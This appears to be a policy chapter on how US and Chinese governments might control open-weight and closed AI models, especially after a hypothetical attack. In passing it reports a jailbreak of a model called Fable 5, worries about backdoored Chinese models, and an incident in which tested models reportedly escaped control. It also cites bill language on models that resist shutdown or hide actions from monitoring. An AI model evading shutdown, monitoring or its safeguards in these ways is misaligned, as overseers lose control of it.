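Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that some officials had already tried to restrict Chinese AI in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence for access to them. It also circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Two security offices considered a public warning. Officials who worried about stifling innovation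 stopped all of these efforts.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026) described current and former Trump advisers spending the following weekend attacking American AI companies, and sometimes each other, over China's progress. Within days, senior officials accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, said it had copied Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported similar accusations from the Treasury secretary, the trade representative and a senior State Department official.

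These speakers had plenty of authority, but they mostly described a threat to American companies' property and the country's technological lead, which is far less serious than a threat to survival. Kratsios even defended open models and ordinary distillation in the same statement. In the joint British and American test that week, Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, which also weakened any claim of immediate danger.

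Others gave more alarming reasons. Senator Tom Cotton warned that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using them, as Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's. Anthropic called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

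The main audience for all this was a small group in the White House. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* recounts a New York Times report that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated what to do with the Treasury and commerce secretaries. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, and discussed which models federal agencies could use. Some of these measures would have been drastic for the companies, but all were familiar tools of trade and procurement policy, and none was aimed at individual users.

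### Resistance from the technology industry

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argued against prohibition, saying that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates its own dangers, including concentration of power. They also asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and pay for computing power and shared training data.

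Willison counted 235 signatories to the letter and thought it was clearly meant to head off a ban. He considered a ban a reasonable worry after the government's treatment of Claude Fable 5, a closed model. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend even though they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

The letter helped its signatories by changing the subject. Officials had been talking about Chinese companies and theft, but the letter does not mention China, as CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out. A politician could support it as a defense of American startups, hospitals and universities, without having to defend Moonshot. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, went further and presented the closed companies as the threat. He wrote that the leading closed labs were already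 a duopoly by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

Both sides had a financial stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and stood to benefit from having fewer cheap rivals. According to the Times report, both AI companies cited national security in pressing for restrictions on Chinese competitors. Former Commerce Department official Christopher Padilla told the paper that the fight was mostly about money and market power. He may be right about the motives, but a company can profit from a restriction and still be right about the danger.

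Both sides could cite the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened the same month. It showed how much damage capable models can do outside their developer's control. But supporters of open weights could point out that Hugging Face used an open model for its analysis only after commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds.

### Why the administration held back

The administration shifted its attention to making American models more competitive. In August it adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models already released. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

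The industry's opposition probably mattered most, because many American companies were already using Chinese models and had few alternatives at that price. Diplomacy may have contributed too. Industry officials did not expect tough measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

Securitization theory fits this outcome fairly well. The speakers had authority, but they disagreed about what was under threat, they had no attack to point to, and the people they needed to persuade had strong reasons to refuse. But ordinary lobbying explains the result just as well, so the episode only weakly supports the theory.

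Bigo's version draws attention to quieter steps under way while officials were still discussing bans. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that the real process was "slower and more durable" than a ban. It consisted of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. Such pressure might lead a company's lawyers to drop a model without any official order. CNAS, a Washington think tank, opposed both a ban and inaction. It wanted the government to gather better evidence on the risks while acting directly against China's AI developers.

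### What the House chairmen asked for

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) from the House Select Committee on China announced the results under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

The chairmen compared Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are worse, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. This is a point of no return in Buzan and colleagues' sense. The chairmen also offered a way out, which was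 to act before the models spread further.

The chairmen had some evidence of danger as well as dependence. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. They cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from the latest model by Zhipu (also called Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu had published the model despite already being on the Entity List.

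The recommendations were milder than the language. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports twelve, including an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a standard for checking where models come from. The chairmen also wanted an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They proposed barring Chinese models only from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

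Their investigation also found reasons for restraint. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that the committees accepted this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one that was built into a larger system could take six months.

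By the end of 2026, two committee chairmen had made a securitizing move against Chinese open models, but they asked for ordinary legislation and procurement rules. They also asked for more American open-weight models.

### What a mass-casualty attack would change

Suppose that an attack in the United States killed several hundred people, and that investigators said the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model.

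An attack would first change who argues for restrictions. In July the case came mainly from trade and technology officials, and other advisers contradicted them in public. After an attack, it would come from the president and the heads of the FBI and the intelligence agencies, who could cite secret evidence that outsiders could not check. The opposition might also be weaker. Sriram Krishnan, who had argued against restrictions inside the White House, had left by July. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who became the public face of the industry's resistance, has since resigned.

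After an attack, officials would justify exceptional measures by talking about protecting lives instead of market share or intellectual property, and they could name people who had died. Opponents would find it much harder to respond with arguments about competition or the cost of software. Sacks's warning about a closed duopoly might still be correct, but few politicians would want to repeat it in the week of the attack.

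An attack would bring open-weight AI to the attention of the whole country, not just a few officials and executives. Research on terrorism suggests that most people's views would change little, though a large attack linked to a foreign rival might have an unusually large effect. The change in Congress could be greater. Members who had never needed a position on open weights would need one within days, and they could lose their seats if they voted against restrictions and a second attack followed.

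Companies would face a similar choice. Many signatories of the July letter use open models but don't depend on Chinese ones, so they could accept restrictions on Chinese models while defending open weights in general. Their coalition would then split over whether to treat Chinese models differently from other open models, a distinction the letter had carefully avoided.

Officials could also introduce exceptional measures more easily than it now appears, because they have already written or discussed several of them. They could quickly revive the draft supply-chain rules, the executive order on hosting and the plans for sanctions. At first these would probably apply to Chinese developers and the American companies that host their models. But they would do little about copies that people already had, and reporters would soon ask why. To give a convincing answer, officials would have to extend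 the measures to the websites that distribute models, the companies that rent out computers, and eventually the people who had downloaded the weights.

A different attack might make a much weaker case for exceptional measures. The South Korean breaches involved a Chinese open model, but they hit banks abroad, and in Washington a committee report covered them in a passage. If a domestic extremist used an American model such as Ergo, there would be no foreign enemy to blame, and Amazon's executives could be called to testify.

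Even after the attack imagined here, Americans could agree that open models were dangerous but disagree about what to do, as the British did over Iraq. Restrictions on Chinese models would probably pass. A ban on all open weights would meet more resistance because it would affect thousands of American businesses that had done nothing wrong, some of which would need months to replace software they depend on.

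## Emergency powers and state control over AI

Congress would probably have to pass a new law to ban all open weights, but existing laws would let a president act against AI companies within hours of an attack. Congress wrote the main ones before ChatGPT existed, so nobody knows exactly what they allow.

### Powers a president already has

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency but doesn't define what counts as one. The declaration lets the president use more than a hundred provisions in other laws, and he has to name the ones he intends to use. Few of them obviously apply to AI. Section 706 of the Communications Act probably comes closest. It allows a president to close or take over radio stations in a national emergency, and wire networks if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about whether it would apply to the internet. Congress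 can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in 2019.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is much more useful to a president who wants to restrict AI. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Trump used the act in 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873, which was meant to stop foreign adversaries from exploiting American communications and computing. In 2024, the Commerce Department used that order to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Officials could try to ban a Chinese AI model in the same way.

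IEEPA would be hard to use if a domestic extremist had attacked with an American model such as Ergo, because the threat has to come from abroad. IEEPA's Berman Amendment also forbids controls on the import or export of "informational materials", such as books and films, in any format. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the Chinese app TikTok partly on this ground. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that even a closed model and its outputs could count as informational materials. The argument seems at least as strong for published weights, but no court has ruled on it, and the government would reply that a model is a tool rather than something people read. Courts may also read IEEPA narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it held that the act does not authorise tariffs.

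The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require export licences for technology that matters to national security, even when no emergency has been declared. The department can add a whole category of technology to a control list, or it can use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence. The rules also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual court review of government agencies.

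The Commerce Department's export controls generally don't cover technology or software that someone has already published. This is the main limit on the controls, and it is especially important for open weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule to control the weights of the most advanced models, but it left out open ones, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Officials could try to narrow the exemption for published material, since it is in the department's own regulations, but they would almost certainly face a First Amendment lawsuit.

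The Defense Production Act of 1950 mostly gives the president power to make companies produce things. If he finds it necessary for national defence, he can make a company put government contracts ahead of other customers, or allocate materials, services and facilities. He doesn't need to declare an emergency, and the act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence. After a cyberattack, he might order AI companies to help hospitals and power companies first, or reserve space in data centres.

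The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the act would be a poor way to take a model off the market, and it is unclear whether a president could use it to make a company build something it doesn't already sell. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years.

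### The steel seizure case

If no statute fits, a president can claim to act on his constitutional authority alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Congress had allowed seizures under certain conditions, including in the original Defense Production Act, but Truman had not followed the required procedures. His lawyers said the Act's procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let the Act's seizure power lapse in 1953.

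Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president defied Congress. A president who seized OpenAI or Anthropic after an attack without authorisation from Congress would therefore probably lose in court.

The ruling gives companies less protection against orders with some basis in a statute, even a doubtful one. The steel companies also waited almost eight weeks for the Supreme Court's decision, and an AI company might have to obey an unlawful order for about as long.

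### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models for the first time, although no attack had occurred. It had previously applied them only to the chips used to train models. That week, Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected users because of its hacking ability.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask Fable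 to read some code and fix the faults. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. According to the article, the method also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit vulnerabilities, which is more worrying than finding them. The administration also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official complained that the company's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust.

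Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, and Fable became available again the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government.

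Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). No statute required this approval. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary model reviews and said it was not making licensing mandatory, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

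### Whether the order was legal

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but its restrictions applied to people from every foreign country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

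The letter also relied on a provision for "interim controls" on emerging technology. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, allows Commerce to impose such controls by telling a company that it needs a licence. But it refers to technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment, so Anthropic could have asked when that process had taken place.

It is harder to say whether letting someone use a chatbot counts as an export. Tech Policy Press observes that export law assumes a transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, while people can use a hosted model from anywhere at any time. A deemed export requires the company to "release" technology to a foreign national, but Fable's users typed questions and got answers without ever seeing the weights. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it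 wrote that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, so giving them access is nearly as bad as giving them the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggested a different argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. That could justify blocking those answers, but the order applied to the models as a whole.

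The essay makes a good case that the order stretched the rules, but no court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. With no ruling against it, the government could send a similar letter to another company.

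### Why the order worked

The order was effective within hours, despite its doubtful legal basis, because Anthropic controlled access to both models. Officials only had to write to one company, which had a great deal to lose by disobeying. A report of a jailbreak was enough to prompt the order, so a government may not need a disaster or a new law to exercise drastic control over closed models.

Under export law, the Commerce Department would have a stronger case for stopping an American company from publishing a model's weights than for stopping it from answering users' questions with the model, because handing over weights is more clearly a release of technology. But once the company publishes the weights, the exemption for published material puts them outside the rules. The company could still take down its download page if officials asked, but that would not settle whether any order can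 reach copies people already have.

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face later used to analyse its break-in. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the release as a response to Washington. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. But the paper's broader argument is convincing. Foreign governments and businesses had just seen American models disappear overnight, so they had good reason to want models that nobody could switch off.

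The claim that the order locked most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models is less convincing. The evidence for it is the share of staff born abroad, but the order did not cover those who had become citizens or permanent residents.

Officials debated restrictions on Kimi K3 a month later, but they could not write to an American company and have it withdraw the model worldwide.

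### Two bills for shutting down models

Members of both parties introduced two bills on 23 July that would give the government clearer authority. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complained that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most of it concerns audits and reporting, but section 8 would authorize emergency orders.

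| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred in which a model resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
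| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Duration | No end date | Up to 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew |
| Review | A petition to the department within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing in the department on a provisional order, and court review once there is a final one |
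| Coverage | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from hosted AI whose development took over $100 million of computing | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Largest penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act have different triggers, which would matter after a deliberate attack. The FRONTIER Act covers the risk that a model will help someone develop or release a chemical, biological or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available elsewhere. The Kill Switch Act mainly describes models that act on their own. If criminals used a closed model to shut down a port, lawyers could dispute whether the model's conduct was "unintended by a developer or operator", because the criminals intended it but the developer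 did not.

Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to both the Fable case and the Hugging Face break-in, but its emergency power doesn't clearly fit either. In the Fable case, officials had heard of a way around the safeguards, but not of an incident that met the bill's definition. The break-in began during a test of OpenAI's models, and the definition excludes incidents in structured testing, though lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models escaped.

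Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company first if the danger seemed too imminent. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A company could therefore wait up to 40 days for a decision.

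No court could review the provisional order during this time, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. An order as short as the one against Fable could therefore end before the company could bring any other challenge. To keep a restriction longer, the secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order, which a court could overturn. Each renewal would require a new finding, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

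Section 8 would restrict presidents as well. It would become the only lawful way for any federal official to limit a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, could still try to use IEEPA or export controls. The restriction also protects only developers, so after an attack with an open model, it would not stop officials from using other laws against websites that distribute the model or people who run it.

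Lieu said in August that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill's text is slightly broader than he suggested, because it could cover a large company that rents out access to an open model on its own servers and earns enough from that business. The department would also have to update its definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available when it does.

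The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open weights. It counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, so the secretary could order a developer not to publish a model. The order would apply to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, companies connected to it, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. It would probably not bind someone who had independently downloaded the weights a month earlier.

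Both bills were still in committee in late summer, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Legislators who wanted to act quickly after an attack could still use the drafts.

### From voluntary review to ownership

Voluntary review is the mildest form of state control over AI companies. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asked developers to let the government test their models' hacking abilities for up to 30 days before release. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that officials had almost certainly not finished deciding which models the review system would cover when the Commerce Department acted against Fable.

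A government request can be hard to refuse even when the law doesn't require a company to comply. About two weeks after the order against Fable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, Axios reported. OpenAI may have agreed with the request, but it had also just seen the government act against a competitor.

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis thought the US government was more likely to rely on soft nationalization, built up through steps like these, than to buy or seize AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a more dramatic change that year. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build human-level AI.

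The best evidence on soft nationalization so far comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began before the Fable order. The company had a military contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the military be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act and to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally apply to businesses linked to foreign adversaries. Dario Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since together they implied that the company was a danger and that its product was essential.

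Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label, which could also lose the company business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law. That designation was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International.

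The dispute suggests that a government can put severe pressure on an AI company without owning it. It also shows why such control might be dangerous, since the Pentagon was trying to remove a limit on surveillance, not to make a model safer. "Nationalization" is too strong a word for what happened, because the company refused the demand, stayed in business and challenged the government in court. Different parts of the government also disagreed about the company. In late June, a few months after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a risk, the Commerce Department was letting it supply its strongest hacking model to defenders of American infrastructure.

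If the model in this dispute had been open-weight, the military could have downloaded a copy and used it for surveillance despite the developer's objections. Releasing a model's weights prevents a government from switching it off for everyone, but it also takes away the developer's power to refuse the government.

A government can also own part of a company. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Graylin and Rosenwasser mention a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public half ownership of the leading AI companies. Governments have sometimes gone further after an attack, as when the US government took over airport screening after 11 September 2001. Taking over an AI company and keeping it working would be much harder, because its most valuable employees could leave.

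### China's emergency and export rules

The Chinese government already has more control over its AI companies than the American government does, so it would need fewer new powers after a disaster. Developers must pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed this filing by the end of 2025, that the regulator can suspend or blacklist providers, and that the state owns shares in leading AI companies.

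Chinese leaders have also planned for an AI emergency. In February 2025 they revised the national emergency plan, which covers disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics, and included AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity and puts the central leadership in charge of responding to the worst. It mostly determines who manages the response, while separate laws provide the emergency powers.

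Export rules could have more effect on people outside China. In 2020, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. In July 2026, it was reported to be considering limits on AI model exports, and draft export controls followed in October. If Beijing applied such controls to weights, it could stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing their next models.

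An attack in America that investigators linked to a Chinese model would give Beijing another reason to limit the release of open models, especially if Washington threatened sanctions. Because the strongest open models come from China, such limits could greatly reduce the supply of new ones everywhere, even if the United States never banned them.

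## What governments can control after weights are released

Neither Washington nor Beijing can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An order to the developer wouldn't help, because the developer has no control over copies that other people hold, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out.

The US government had the same problem in 2013 with plans for a 3D-printed gun. A Texas group called Defense Distributed published the plans for the plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department cited export rules and told the group to take the files down. The group complied, but copies were already on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay.

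A government that wants control after release has to act on something other than the developer's copy of the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. These range from the next model a company plans to release to the people who already have the last one, and the controls get roughly more intrusive in that order.

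### Future releases and hosting sites

Governments could start by requiring developers to test models before releasing them. Dario Amodei proposed this in July for both open and closed models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Z.ai did something similar voluntarily in August. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Mandatory testing would mostly limit developers' freedom to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

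Controlling future releases doesn't remove existing copies, but it limits how dangerous open models can become. People who hold a model can retrain it or give it better tools, but they can't make it match next year's models without far more computing power. If new releases stopped, defenders would keep improving while the best open model available to attackers stayed roughly the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly treats non-proliferation as a way to buy time for society to become more resilient rather than a permanent solution.

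The main gap in government control is foreign developers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, but Moonshot still released Kimi K3's weights a few days later, on 27 July.

Governments can also order websites to stop distributing a model. Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order could remove a model from the place where most people would look for it. That would stop many casual downloads. An order covering every Chinese model would also affect a great deal of lawful use, since these models made up 41 per cent of the site's downloads by August (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*).

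People could still get the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs, or directly from one another. *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives* names two services, HuggingBay and Llama Garden, that help people find others who are sharing models. Modified copies also make control harder. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and Tse and colleagues note that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

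A Senate defence bill tries to cover altered copies by barring the Defense Department from using both listed Chinese models and models substantially derived from them, Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. A contractor can be asked to account for the origins of the few models it uses. This would be much harder for a website with millions of uploads, and according to War on the Rocks, it is unclear whether such sites should have any legal duty to check what they distribute.

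### Cloud providers and chip clusters

Someone who has downloaded a very large model still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip holds 141 gigabytes and costs tens of thousands of dollars, so few lone attackers could buy 20. But renting 20 chips for a day would cost $1,440, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. The price of hardware is therefore a weak barrier unless rental companies check their customers.

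In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The rule never took effect. Identity checks would deter some attackers and give police a record to search afterwards, while reducing customers' privacy modestly. But they would not show what a customer was running, and to find out, a provider might have to inspect rented machines where hospitals and businesses keep confidential data.

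Cloud controls also miss small models, privately owned machines and foreign providers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 30 countries with public cloud facilities that offer specialised AI chips.

Large clusters of chips are easier to find, because they need a great deal of electricity and have few possible owners. Gomes cites 2025 data in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster computing power and China about 15 per cent. Controls on clusters could prevent people from training new frontier models or running thousands of copies of an old one at once, but they would not stop someone from running one copy on one server. Almost all the loss of privacy and freedom would fall on the companies that own or rent the clusters.

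Gomes wants future chips to be able to prove what kind of work they are doing, so that governments could enforce limits without restricting who holds the weights. He acknowledges that older chips are a problem and that such a system would need protections for civil liberties. In ordinary laptops, the same feature would become a way to monitor the public. Smugglers would also try to get around the system. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

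### Materials needed for an attack

Some attackers need to buy materials as well as run a model. European Union law requires businesses to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs. As a similar defence against biological attacks, Tse and colleagues give the example of mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order.

These checks work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or a book. They affect the privacy of buyers of a few unusual products, and most of those buyers are laboratories and businesses. Attackers may still steal the material, make it themselves or find an unregulated substitute. The checks also do nothing to stop cyberattacks, the kind of attack that open models are best at, because hackers don't need special materials.

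### Network traffic, devices and people

Governments could order internet providers to block sites that distribute a model, or to inspect traffic for people downloading it. Blocking would stop people who give up easily. File-sharing networks usually expose their users' internet addresses, so police could identify some of them. But encryption hides most traffic, people can share a model on a hard drive, and a model on someone's own computer can run without an internet connection. Inspection would also cover everyone who uses the network.

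Governments could also require software on phones and computers that looks for banned files. In 2021 Apple announced a system to check iPhone photos against a database of known child abuse images before they reached its servers. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the next year. A scanner that looked for exact copies of a model would fail once someone had changed a single number in the file. A looser scanner would catch more altered copies but also flag more lawful models. An attacker could avoid both kinds by using a computer without the scanner, while everyone else's files would remain open to inspection.

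The most intrusive option is to control the users. A government could make it a crime to possess the weights without a licence, or monitor the messages and purchases of people it suspected of having them. These measures could reach people however they got the model, but they would miss anyone who gave no sign of having it, and they would restrict researchers and businesses that had done nothing wrong. A warrant to search one suspect's computer is far less intrusive, but police need a reason to suspect that person.

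### Whether a ban would work

Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the government would ban open weights soon after the first serious attack using an open-weight model. Even if he is right, the government might not be able to enforce the ban.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the government to outlaw those that fail safety tests. He argues that most people would need a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud company to get or run such a model, and that US law can reach both. He thinks a ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to get it. He compares this to gun control, which he says governments enforce imperfectly but to good effect.

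MacCarthy also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposite view that a ban would stop only legitimate American users while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." An analysis in Just Security likewise predicted that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective".

Both sides seem partly right, because a ban would affect some users more than others. Companies would mostly obey, which is why a trade group for small technology firms called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Casual attackers might give up or switch to a weaker model, but a skilled group would probably keep its copy.

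Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a related choice, in which a developer decides whether to release a model at all. Each group may eventually get an adequate substitute by other means, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release. If a group waits an average of 1/λ years for one, the share still without it after *t* years is

e^(−λt)

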